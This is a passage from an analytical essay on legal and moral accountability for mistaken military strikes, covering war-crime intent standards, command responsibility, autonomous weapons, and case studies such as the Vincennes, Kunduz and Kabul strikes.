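Long before the Protocol, courts were judging commanders by the information they had at the time. In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic's German army was retreating across Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, and he believed that Soviet forces would pursue it. He had his troops evacuate the population and destroy housing, roads and anything else a pursuer could use. The pursuit never came. In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in retrospect and that Rendulic might have judged wrongly. It still acquitted him on that charge, because the situation as it appeared to him at the time allowed him to conclude honestly that the destruction was urgently necessary.

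Military lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, and it's easy to overstate. The charge concerned property and evacuation, and the same tribunal sentenced him to twenty years in prison for other crimes, including reprisal killings of civilians. "Honest judgement" is also a lenient test, since an officer can honestly believe something absurd. Later courts have applied a stricter one. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried General Stanislav Galić for the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. In its 2003 judgment, it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. This test protects a commander from being judged in hindsight but does not excuse her for ignoring the video her staff had already collected.

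Courts therefore ignore moral luck when deciding whether an attack was lawful. A lawful attack does not become unlawful because the family was in the cellar, and a careless attack is unlawful even if it kills nobody.

### From a breach to a crime

A commander who breaks one of these rules has not necessarily committed a war crime. A prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind, the "mental element" of the crime. Lawyers usually distinguish four levels. A person acts with purpose if she means to cause a result, and with knowledge if she knows it will follow. She is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if she should have noticed the risk but did not. Recklessness is roughly equivalent to what lawyers in continental Europe call *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it.

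The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets high requirements for both of the crimes that could apply to an air strike. One is intentionally directing attacks against civilians. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, separates the act of attacking from the circumstance that the people under attack are civilians. Under the court's rules, the accused must have intended the attack and known that the people were civilians. Nobody has to die for this to be a crime, whereas the equivalent crime in the Protocol requires death or serious injury.

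The other crime is launching an excessive attack. The accused must have known that the attack would cause civilian losses "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. The words "clearly" and "overall" are not in the Protocol's rule on proportionality, and both make a conviction harder. The court's rules also require that the accused personally judged the losses to be excessive, based on the information she had. An officer who sincerely thought that destroying one radio mast justified forty civilian deaths might therefore escape conviction, though a court could well disbelieve her. Gaeta points out that the Statute includes this crime only for international conflicts, which leaves out most counter-insurgency wars.

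Under Article 30 of the Statute, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes liability only if it negates the mental element. This is more a consequence of the definitions than a special defence. If a commander truly believes that a family home is a command post, she does not know that she is attacking civilians, so she lacks the knowledge the crime requires. Hathaway and Khan note that this is true even if her belief was unreasonable. However, the more unreasonable the belief, the less likely judges are to accept that she held it.

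Under these definitions, even a commander who skips the last check to save time is not a war criminal. But her own army may court-martial her for neglecting her duty or remove her from command.

### When a "mistake" may still be a crime

Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, and Azmat Khan, an investigative reporter, argue that governments are often wrong to treat the word "mistake" as settling the question of guilt, because outside the ICC recklessness can be enough for a war crime. The ICRC has held this position for decades. In its commentary on the Protocol, it interprets "wilfully" as covering someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The ICTY adopted that reading in the Galić case and excluded only negligence. A committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia also applied a standard of "intention or recklessness" to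 disproportionate attacks.

One objection is that the drafters of the Rome Statute considered recklessness and left it out. Hathaway and Khan answer that narrow definitions make sense for the ICC because it is a court of last resort for the gravest crimes. Articles 10 and 22 of the Statute also preserve the rest of international law, so a national court could convict a commander whom the ICC could not.

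This seems right about how the Statute relates to other law, but some of the precedents are more useful than others. Several of the judgments they cite concern the killing of detainees, crimes by members of a joint enterprise or aid to a rebel army, and none of these resembles a commander choosing a target from video. They acknowledge that the case law is inconsistent and that the ICTY rejected recklessness for one form of murder. The Protocol itself requires knowledge for the grave breach of launching an excessive attack. Their argument is therefore strongest against an officer who doesn't care whether a target is military or civilian, and weaker against one who underestimates how many people are inside a military target.

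Jens Ohlin, another American law professor, objects that if "intentionally" includes recklessness, every commander who knowingly accepts lawful civilian deaths has intentionally attacked civilians. Hathaway and Khan regard collateral damage as a separate issue, and they seem to be right. The commander who attacks the ammunition depot knows that the caretaker and his wife will die, but she has no doubt that the depot is a military objective. A reckless attacker is unsure whether there is a military objective at all and attacks anyway. Ohlin proposes a new crime of recklessly attacking civilians, which would avoid stretching the word "intentionally".

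Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, distinguishes reasonable honest mistakes from unreasonable ones. An unreasonable mistake breaches the duty to take precautions even if nobody is guilty of a crime. The American crew who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 were relying on an outdated map. In his view, their mistake was honest but probably unreasonable, because the people planning the attack could have taken feasible precautions to avoid it. Hathaway and Khan observe that his test is closer to negligence than to recklessness. It is therefore better suited to deciding whether an army broke the law than whether to imprison someone.

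Hathaway and Khan also criticise all these standards because courts examine one incident at a time, and so have no good way to ask why an army keeps making the same error. In the part of the article on reform, to which Khan did not contribute, Hathaway argues that more prosecutions would do little about faulty systems and that it would be better to emphasise states' duty to correct them.

### What the state answers for

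A state can break international law through its soldiers even if none of them has committed a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The Geneva Conventions also require states to respect the Conventions, ensure respect for them, and suppress breaches. A state that commits a wrongful act must make reparation for it, which can include compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong.

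Responsibility still depends on a breach, and Gaeta and Milanovic disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can count as one. Milanovic infers from the structure of the rules that it generally cannot, while Gaeta thinks that such a mistake does not affect whether a state has broken the prohibition on attacking civilians. Gaeta's view would help victims because they would not have to prove what an officer believed, and the army usually holds that evidence. But it would not make the cellar strike unlawful, because the commander attacked a real command post and the proportionality rule itself refers to what she could expect. The disagreement matters when an attacked house turns out to be only a home.

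| What the commander does | Guilty of a war crime at the ICC? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? | Has her state broken the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the command post after all reasonable checks; a family is in the cellar | No | No | No |
| Skips a feasible last check without thinking of the risk | No | No | Yes |
| Suspects that the house is an ordinary home and attacks without finding out | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
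| Takes every reasonable precaution but mistakes a home for a command post | No | No | Disputed |

In all but one of these cases the commander probably escapes conviction on either standard, although in one of them she was plainly careless.

### Liability for what subordinates do

Command responsibility applies when someone else commits the crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) set out the elements in Article 28 of the Rome Statute in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. There must be a superior and subordinates. The superior must have known, or should have known, that the subordinates were committing crimes or about to commit them. She must also have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to pass the matter to investigators.

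The relationship between superior and subordinate depends on effective control, meaning the actual ability to prevent or punish crimes. Formal rank only creates a presumption of that control. A militia leader with no official post may have it because his men obey him, and a general may lack it because his orders no longer reach anyone.

The law on how much a commander must have known to be liable for his troops' crimes has changed since 1945. General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines when his troops killed large numbers of civilians, many of them in Manila. He told an American military commission that he had neither ordered the killings nor known of them, and that the American advance had broken his communications. The commission convicted him, stressing that the crimes were widespread and that he had made no effective attempt to discover and control them.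 The US Supreme Court declined to intervene, with two justices dissenting, and the army hanged him in February 1946.

Critics have read the verdict as punishing him for holding command when terrible things happened, because the commission never clearly found that he knew. A kinder reading is that a commander cannot protect himself by failing to find out. Later law has followed the second reading. In 1948 another Nuremberg tribunal required personal neglect by the commander, amounting to wanton disregard of his subordinates' actions. The standard in the ICTY's statute was "knew or had reason to know", and its judges required that the commander had at least some information that put him on notice. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the test is whether a military commander "should have known", which Hathaway and Khan liken to negligence. The treaty is thus stricter with a commander whose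 troops commit crimes than with one who orders a disastrous attack herself.

The ICC's main case on Article 28 shows how much room the rest of the test leaves. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, led a militia that entered the Central African Republic in 2002 and murdered, raped and looted there. The court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to eighteen years. In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that many of the criminal acts were outside the charges and that the trial judges had wrongly concluded that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. It found that they had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country. It added that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not use hindsight to list the ones he missed.

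That principle is fair and close to the one in Rendulic's case, but a commander can satisfy it with inquiries he never meant to succeed. The trial judges believed Bemba had acted largely to protect his militia's reputation. The appeal judges thought the trial judges had relied too heavily on his motives.

Judges also disagree about what a commander is guilty of. Article 28 requires the crimes to happen "as a result of" her failure to control her forces, yet a failure to punish a crime comes too late to have caused it. The ICTY held in the Halilović case that a commander is responsible for neglecting her own duty, not as though she had committed the crimes herself. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer this view because it ties liability to her own fault. Command responsibility therefore doesn't punish commanders simply for being in charge.

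Command responsibility also requires a crime by someone else. Suppose a commander knows that her aircrews are using bad maps and does nothing, and a crew honestly mistakes a school for a barracks. The crew has committed no war crime, because they did not know they were attacking civilians. On the usual reading, command responsibility therefore cannot make the commander liable, even though she was much more at fault than the crew.

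### When the weapon selects the target

Suppose the commander instead launches the loitering munition that searches for a command post's radio emissions. It detects similar signals from a clinic's radio and strikes the clinic, killing nine people. She never considered the clinic, so one might think she did not attack it, or that nobody did.

Gaeta rejects this conclusion. The crimes in question consist of directing, making or launching an attack, and the person who uses the weapon does that whatever it then hits. The victims' civilian status is a circumstance of the attack, and the act is the same whether or not a software failure caused the weapon to hit them. Lawyers would say the same of a bomb with a broken guidance fin. She does not accept that the machine could be the perpetrator, since it is legally a tool, however unpredictable.

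She is also doubtful about prosecuting programmers for war crimes, because they usually work in peacetime and without any link to a particular conflict. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, and she suggests that courts might one day treat this as a duty of the individuals involved too, though nobody has yet tested the idea.

Bérénice Boutin has argued that when nobody can intervene after launch, the link between human conduct and the resulting breach may be too weak for the usual rules to make the state responsible. Gaeta replies that those rules require people to have acted for the state, not to have caused the breach, and soldiers who launch a weapon in war are acting for the state. If she were wrong, an army could avoid responsibility by buying software it could not explain.

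This makes the attack on the clinic the commander's act, but her guilt depends on what she knew about the weapon. Suppose she had read test results showing that it strikes the wrong kind of object in two per cent of attacks. Knowing of that risk when she launches one munition is far from knowing that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events, so she lacks intent under the Rome Statute.

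If her force launches 200 of them during a campaign, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 98 per cent, and the average number is four. Whoever approves the whole campaign is nearly certain that the weapon will hit something it should not. That knowledge does not amount to intent, because the Statute defines these crimes in terms of attacks, not campaigns. Every general also knows that soldiers will kill some civilians by mistake over a long war, and knowing this doesn't make each mistake a murder.

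In reality, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Gaeta cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that identical systems are likely to share any flaw. The munition might work perfectly in most places and fail wherever there is a clinic. A commander who knows this and still launches it near clinics is much more culpable than one who knows only its average error rate. Gaeta thinks that a person who uses a weapon after earlier unintended strikes could have intent. That seems right if those strikes show that another is almost certain. Otherwise, they are better evidence of recklessness than of intent.

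Courts would then have to decide whether recklessness is enough. Gaeta cites a 2021 article by Marta Bo, which says that most indiscriminate attacks will go unpunished at the ICC unless "intentionally" in the Rome Statute includes the most serious kinds of risk-taking.

A recklessness standard would also leave open how much risk is unjustifiable. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo notes that states have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. A rate measured on one set of data may also be a poor guide to how the weapon will perform somewhere new, so the commander may know the two per cent figure but not the rate in this district. Where the weapon is used matters too, since one that cannot tell a tank from a bus may be lawful in a desert with no buses.

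A commander cannot simply add the expected errors to her estimate of collateral damage. Proportionality weighs civilian losses against the advantage of attacking a military objective, and a strike on a clinic with no soldiers in it offers no such advantage to weigh against the deaths.

### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

If a commander's intent is too hard to prove, prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, which has a lower standard of "should have known". Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a highly autonomous weapon can count as a subordinate. They write about cyber weapons, but much of their reasoning would apply equally to a loitering munition.

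Some writers point out that soldiers make their own decisions and are still subordinates because they work within a system of command. An autonomous weapon also works within such a system. The commander can give it instructions, monitor it, replace it and perhaps switch it off. Whether this amounts to effective control depends on how the weapon works. These writers consider control doubtful for a weapon like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, because its operators could not communicate with it once it was inside a closed network.

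On one view, a commander's duties regarding an autonomous weapon resemble her duties towards troops. Before deployment, she must understand the weapon's limits and have its defects identified and corrected. During an operation, she must intervene if she learns that it is about to attack civilians. Afterwards, she can have it repaired or withdraw it, though she cannot punish it. On this view, a commander who takes over a unit and learns of an earlier unlawful strike by one of its weapons must also have that weapon repaired or withdraw it.

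The hardest step is to show that a machine can commit a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias first suggest that a weapon could have knowledge, since it can register a circumstance and calculate what will follow. This is not very convincing, because a thermostat does something similar when it registers the temperature and turns on the heat. They prefer to argue that command responsibility requires only a wrongful act by the subordinate, not a guilty mind. They compare the weapon to a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier may not be guilty, but his commander still had a duty to stop him.

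That comparison has some force, and it would also cover the aircrews with bad maps. But treating the weapon as a subordinate creates an odd difference in liability. If the commander carelessly drops an ordinary bomb on the clinic, she is not guilty at the ICC, because negligence is not enough. If she carelessly launches an autonomous weapon at it, she could be guilty, because she "should have known" what her subordinate would do. One could defend the difference by arguing that people who use unpredictable weapons should meet a higher standard. But it would be more honest to create an offence for using such weapons carelessly than to treat the weapon as a soldier. The argument is also weakest where it is most needed, because the less a commander can influence a weapon after launch, the harder it is to show effective control.

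### Is the gap any different from the old one?

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics overstate the problem. He argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that human soldiers and autonomous weapons do not differ significantly as far as criminal responsibility is concerned. A soldier who attacks a bus in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank is not a war criminal. A soldier is also not criminally responsible if a normally reliable missile malfunctions and he had no reason to suspect that it would. On Heller's view, autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen the existing gap in responsibility. He expects them to narrow it, because they should eventually identify targets more accurately than people who are tired, frightened and biased.

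Bo concedes that the gap already exists. She first objects to comparing human errors with machine errors. Armies mostly plan to combine people and software, so few errors are purely one or the other. Programmers choose what the system looks for, other people label its training data, and its output influences what an officer decides. It's also hard to say whether people or machines are more accurate when armies publish so little about how often their own people make mistakes.

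Bo also objects that an existing gap in liability is no reason to accept another. Lawmakers chose definitions aimed at intended harm, and prosecutors rarely bring cases about unintended harm, but both could change. She expects courts to pay more attention to the risks a user could foresee and to failures to supervise or intervene. She also warns that courts may blame the nearest operator for an error that began with someone else, as has happened in some aviation accidents in which automated systems did much of the flying.

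Heller seems right about the current law. In the clinic case, the commander escapes conviction for the same reason as the soldier who mistook the bus, and Bo doesn't show otherwise. Heller's point about numbers is also important. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians by mistake, it would be strange to reject them because no one could go to prison for the remaining deaths. But this argument depends on a prediction about accuracy in real wars, and Bo has good reasons to doubt that anyone can verify it yet.

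Even if the number of mistakes is the same, an investigator can ask different questions in the two cases. The soldier formed a belief about the vehicle, so the investigator can ask him what he saw, how long he looked and why he didn't wait. Nobody formed a belief about the clinic. The relevant decisions were about the target profile, the tests, and the area and length of the mission, and different people may have made them months apart. If one of those people was reckless, the evidence will be in test reports and launch settings, and a prosecutor will have a case only if the army kept those records.

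## What investigations of real operations show

When a strike kills the wrong people, officers usually investigate and record who knew what, and when. Their reports, and the court judgments that sometimes follow, are the best evidence of how real commanders answer for deaths like those in the cellar strike. Nobody stood trial for the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the bombing of two fuel tankers near Kunduz in 2009, the attack on a hospital in the same city in 2015 or the Kabul drone strike of 2021. In most of these cases a senior officer still said he was responsible, though the officers did not all mean the same thing by it.

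### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that linked a powerful radar to computers and missiles. The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and his crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

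Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, reconstructed the error for the Navy's history office. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which Iran's air force also used. An operator on the Vincennes picked up a military identification signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground, and matched it to the airliner. The airliner was sending the correct civilian signal, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both. A sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the timetable crossed a time zone and the plane was 27 minutes late.

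Rogers then asked about the airliner by its track number, but the computer had since given that number to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. He heard that the contact was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The cruiser's own radar showed the airliner climbing.

In 1988 General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, had explained the false report differently. His review, part of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, described a petty officer who kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects information that doesn't fit what he expects. The officer in charge of air defence passed the reports to Rogers without checking the display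 in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The two explanations are compatible, since a confused track number could have started the belief and stress could have kept it going. But if Cox is right, the automated system contributed to the error.

Rogers had about four minutes' warning, but Crist estimated that Rogers had less than one minute to decide. His air-defence officer asked to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited because it was giving off no radar signals that would confirm it was a fighter. He gave the order to fire when it was about nine miles away.

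Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed and found no culpable conduct on board. Crowe thought the false altitude probably had not decided the outcome, but Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crist sent the air-defence officer a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew on Crowe's advice. There were no other individual penalties. The Navy planned to change the ship's displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

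Crowe also cleared the Aegis system, writing that it "performed as designed", that its data were accurate, and that nobody had ever claimed it could identify types of aircraft. But the large screens that Rogers relied on couldn't show altitude in real time. To check whether the aircraft was climbing, he would have had to consult a small console during a gun battle, one he normally left to others. Crowe recommended adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screen. So the design was part of the problem, and whoever approved it had some responsibility for what Rogers did not see.

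The finding that Rogers acted prudently also depends on how far back one looks. An Iranian boat had fired about ten rounds ahead of his helicopter, probably as a warning. Rogers chased the boats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, and the admiral who gave him permission to open fire did not know where he was. Crowe told reporters that the ship had been in international waters, and later admitted that this was wrong. Some other captains in the area thought Rogers had been too aggressive and had created his own emergency. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides, told the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* that headquarters had ordered the cruiser to back off from an Iranian warship in an earlier encounter.

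Carlson realized that day that the aircraft was an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed an Aegis ship would have better information than he did.

The reviewers' main arguments concerned the last few minutes. Judged on those alone, Rogers resembles the commander in the cellar strike, but he may have been at fault earlier that morning for getting into a position where he had only minutes to decide.

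Rogers took full responsibility in a statement within days and said he had believed he was defending his ship, the Los Angeles Times reported in *‘Devastated by Tragedy,’ They Recall Son’s Career*. He first faced the press in October, when he brought the Vincennes home to San Diego. According to the newspaper's *Crew That Downed Iran Airliner Returns*, he said that the crew had been devastated, that he had gone over those seconds "100 times, 1,000 times", and that "My decisions were correct." He blamed Iran for most of what happened. When a reporter for an Iranian immigrants' radio programme asked how he really felt, he said the deaths were a tragedy but that "my absolute responsibility was for the safety of my ship and my crew".

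Williams would recognise part of this, because Rogers grieved over what he had done and still stood by his decision. But Rogers described his responsibility as something he owed his crew, and said much less about what he owed the passengers' families. Reagan's *Statement on the Destruction of an Iranian Jetliner by the United States* (1988) had likewise expressed deep regret and called the shooting a "proper defensive action" within hours, before any investigation. Years later Habib Ahmadzadeh, an Iranian naval captain, wrote to Rogers. The campaigners who published his message as *Letter from Capt. Ahmadzadeh to US Navy Captain Rogers* noted that Rogers had not replied.

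In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. It paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. By then Rogers had retired with a Legion of Merit for his time in command, awarded with a citation that didn't mention the airliner.

### Colonel Klein and the fuel tankers

Colonel Georg Klein had hours to decide what to do about two fuel tankers that Taliban fighters hijacked on the night of 3 September 2009. The tankers had stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river, a few kilometres from the German base he commanded, and he feared that the fighters would use them as bombs against the base. Infrared video from American jets showed a crowd around the tankers, but not who was in it. An Afghan informant repeatedly told Klein's staff by telephone that everyone there was an insurgent, but many were villagers who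 had come for the fuel.

Klein's side had obtained the jets by reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy, although no German soldiers were near the tankers. The pilots suggested flying low over the crowd first to scatter it. Klein refused, and early on 4 September the pilots dropped two bombs on his order. The number of dead remains in dispute. Germany later paid $5,000 for each of 91 dead and 11 seriously injured people, voluntarily and without admitting fault.

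Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010, about five weeks after formally opening it, because Klein had been convinced that only insurgents were present. The army found no disciplinary offence. Abdul Hanan, whose sons, aged twelve and eight, had died in the strike, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. He complained that the investigation had been inadequate and that he had not been able to participate in it effectively. *Hanan v. Germany* was therefore about whether Germany had investigated properly, not whether Klein should have ordered the strike.

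In February 2021 the court's Grand Chamber found no violation. The judges were uneasy that Klein's own troops had made the first assessment at the site. They decided this had not undermined the investigation because the case against Klein depended on what he believed, and nobody could have later altered the cockpit recordings and infrared video that were evidence of his belief.

This reasoning follows from the legal definitions of the crimes, and it allowed the prosecutor to close the case without establishing exactly how many people had died or who they were. Those facts mattered to a father who had lost two sons. A criminal investigation is a poor way to give relatives an explanation, because it can properly end before anyone has worked out what happened to their family.

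German newspapers reported that Klein took responsibility for the order when he testified to a parliamentary inquiry behind closed doors in 2010. He became a brigadier general three years later. Three officials in Berlin, however, lost their posts over the failure to give the public information about the strike, including evidence of civilian deaths. The minister who had run the defence ministry at the time resigned from the cabinet, and his successor dismissed the country's top soldier and a senior official.

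### A hospital and a white Toyota

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Hathaway and Khan put the death toll at forty-two. American special forces had asked the crew to attack a different building, which the Taliban had seized. US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, that some of the aircraft's electronics had failed, and that the coordinates led the crew to an empty field. The crew then looked for a building that matched the description they had heard and chose the hospital. The charity telephoned American officers during the attack, but the gunship had stopped firing by the time the commander on the ground realised what was happening.

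General John Campbell, who led US forces in Afghanistan, told senators that the decision was made within the US chain of command and that "The hospital was mistakenly struck." The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, with administrative penalties such as removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining. Central Command accepted that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but held that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

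The sixteen were therefore at fault by the army's own account, though not criminals. Removal from command is a serious penalty for an officer. But the military announced it as a personnel matter, so the families could not easily learn who had done what or why it considered a reprimand enough.

The American military had eight hours to find its mistake before the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed thirteen American service members and some 170 Afghans at the airport. On the day of the strike, analysts followed a white Toyota through the city because they believed its driver was working with Islamic State and carrying explosives. He actually worked for an American charity. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the Pentagon, blamed confirmation bias. Talbert and Wolfendale write that the operators assumed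 this was the car they were looking for and interpreted what it did accordingly. Video also showed at least one child near the site a couple of minutes before the missile hit.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs at first called the US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 a "righteous strike". Less than three weeks later, after reporters had traced the driver of the targeted car, General Kenneth McKenzie of Central Command apologised and said that as the combatant commander he was fully responsible. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, investigated and found errors but no breach of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. McKenzie's statement was an unusually clear acceptance of responsibility by a commander for something his subordinates had done. What the statement committed him to is less clear, since he kept his post and others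 explained what had happened.

| Operation | What the decision-makers believed | What might have corrected them | Heaviest known penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A fighter was diving at the ship | A look at the altitude reading, or a call from the Sides | A letter of censure, later withdrawn |
| Fuel tankers, 2009 | Everyone at the tankers was an insurgent | A low pass by the jets | None for Klein |
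| Hospital, 2015 | The building was a Taliban position | The list of protected sites | Removal from command |
| Kabul, 2021 | The driver was carrying a bomb | Somebody with the job of doubting the identification | None |

In all four cases, something that might have corrected the mistake was available or easy to arrange. This is easier to see afterwards, and it doesn't prove that anyone was culpable. The severity of punishment does not correspond to the number of dead or to how long the commander had to think.

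### Commanders who answer without personal fault

US Navy regulations call a commanding officer's responsibility for her command "absolute" and say that she can delegate authority but not that responsibility. A captain answers for a grounding even if it happens while he is asleep. A senior officer told Stars and Stripes (1988) that the safety of a ship at sea "cannot be a shared responsibility". The newspaper found that many naval officers sympathised with Rogers and would probably have done the same, but were uneasy in principle about excusing a captain for his crew's errors. Rogers could hardly have expected to keep his command if his crew had misread a chart instead of an altitude.

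One reason the Navy treated Rogers differently is that combat leaves less room for care than navigation does. Crowe argued that a captain in battle has to rely on his subordinates and must have some latitude. The wording of the rule suggests another reason. It makes the captain responsible for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the command, which means the ship and the people aboard, not strangers in an airliner. Rogers's answer to the Iranian reporter was close to a paraphrase of the rule.

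The case of the USS Stark supports this. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Her captain had not fired on the jet, and the Navy relieved him and reprimanded him. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules, which stressed that they need not wait to be shot at. The captain of the Vincennes, who killed 290 strangers while defending his crew, kept his command. The cases aren't perfectly comparable, because the Navy did think the Stark's captain was at fault, but any captain in the Gulf in 1988 could see that failing to defend his crew was the mistake that would end his career.

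An institution that holds commanders responsible whether or not they were at fault can also easily start looking for fault. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan while her captain was asleep in his cabin, and seven sailors drowned. The Navy relieved him, as its custom required, but then charged him with negligent homicide. It later dropped that charge, then the remaining charges, and finally censured him.

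Australia tried to keep responsibility separate from fault. In November 2020 the Australian Defence Force published a redacted report by Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, on its special forces in Afghanistan. He reported credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people, none of them in the heat of battle. His inquiry was administrative and did not determine criminal guilt. He placed most of the blame on the corporals and sergeants who led patrols. He found no evidence that the officers above them had known of the killings or been recklessly indifferent to them.

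He nonetheless held that troop, squadron and task group commanders bore "moral command responsibility" for what happened under their command, "regardless of personal fault". This is wider than the legal doctrine of command responsibility. Brereton recommended that the authorities review those officers' decorations. He reasoned that a medal for distinguished command is awarded for how the command went, and that these commands could no longer be called distinguished. The authorities can withdraw such an honour without saying that the officer did anything wrong, just as an athlete may have to return a relay medal because a teammate cheated.

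In September 2024 the defence minister, Richard Marles, announced that a small number of officers, fewer than ten according to press reports, would lose their decorations. The government let the task group's members keep a unit citation that Brereton had wanted to revoke, after veterans protested that revoking it would punish thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Critics also complained that the most senior officers were not penalised. Brereton had not extended responsibility to them because he judged that the headquarters above the task group did not have enough control over it. A principle that dispenses with fault does need some other limit, but senior officers will usually find it easier than junior officers to invoke a lack of control.

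The officers who lost medals probably felt punished, whatever the minister said, because the loss was public and came just after people had read about murders. Even so, the Australian approach makes more sense than the American treatment of Rogers, who received a medal for the period in which his ship destroyed an airliner. The United States could have declined to honour his command without blaming him.

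### Are these honest mistakes?

Officials described the hospital attack as a "tragic accident" and the Kabul strike as an "honest mistake". Talbert and Wolfendale assess these descriptions using political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine accidents and systemic collateral damage. A genuine accident is a death that nobody wanted and nobody could reasonably have foreseen, so the people who caused it are not to blame. Systemic collateral damage occurs when an organisation's practices make accidents predictably recur. Even if no one foresaw a particular death, the organisation should have foreseen deaths like it.

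Talbert and Wolfendale propose a principle of the moral equality of non-combatants for judging whether an army has cared enough about preventing civilian deaths. Applying it means considering how much certainty Americans would demand if a foreign army were aiming at a car in an American city. They think that the US drone programme falls far short of that standard. Pilots rarely learn why somebody is a target. The military has covered up or poorly investigated many civilian deaths, so its own people can't learn how often they are wrong. It has also failed to investigate questions that it could have answered, such as how far bias affects its choice of targets.

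The four cases give this argument some support. The doctors who studied the Vincennes described people who saw what they expected to see, and 33 years later Said described the same error in the Kabul strike. By then the military had known about this kind of error for a generation, so it can't have come as much of a surprise.

Armies also misidentify people they plainly care about. Ramos's platoon, for example, shot two of its own Rangers, and nobody would infer that he had too little regard for Rangers. Misidentification is therefore weak evidence of disregard, even when it recurs, since it may recur because identification is hard. This is a better defence of the officers here than one Talbert and Wolfendale discuss, from the philosophers John Doris and Dominic Murphy. Doris and Murphy argue that people who commit atrocities usually have an excuse, because war and military culture damage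 their moral judgement. That is an odd defence of officers who didn't set out to do anything they thought wrong.

The principle of equality is also less decisive in the Kabul case than it looks. The analysts believed the car might carry a bomb to an airport crowded with Afghan civilians. Someone who valued every civilian equally would still have had to weigh the people near the car against the people at the airport gate. She would have wanted better evidence, but she might have thought she could not wait for it.

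Finally, a blameworthy institution can contain blameless people. Talbert and Wolfendale accept that a commander's belief may be honest and reasonable even if fuller information would have changed it. An officer who relies on a properly checked report shows no lack of regard for civilians, so on their theory she is not to blame. An individual is to blame only if they knew the checks were bad and didn't fix them, or chose not to find out.

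This reply seems right about many individuals but fairly weak about armies. Friendly fire shows that careful people make such errors, but it doesn't explain why a gunship took off without the list of protected sites, or why nobody in Kabul had the job of arguing that the driver was innocent. Those are choices about how much trouble to take. Officials tend to call a whole operation an honest mistake. That would be a reasonable description of the last minute on the Vincennes, but a much less reasonable one of the whole operation, including the pursuit into Iranian waters and the design of the screens.

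Talbert and Wolfendale think liability should depend on fault, so they don't want to make soldiers liable for every disproportionate strike. They would prefer the military to change its procedures and talk more candidly about the deaths it causes.

### What the files leave out

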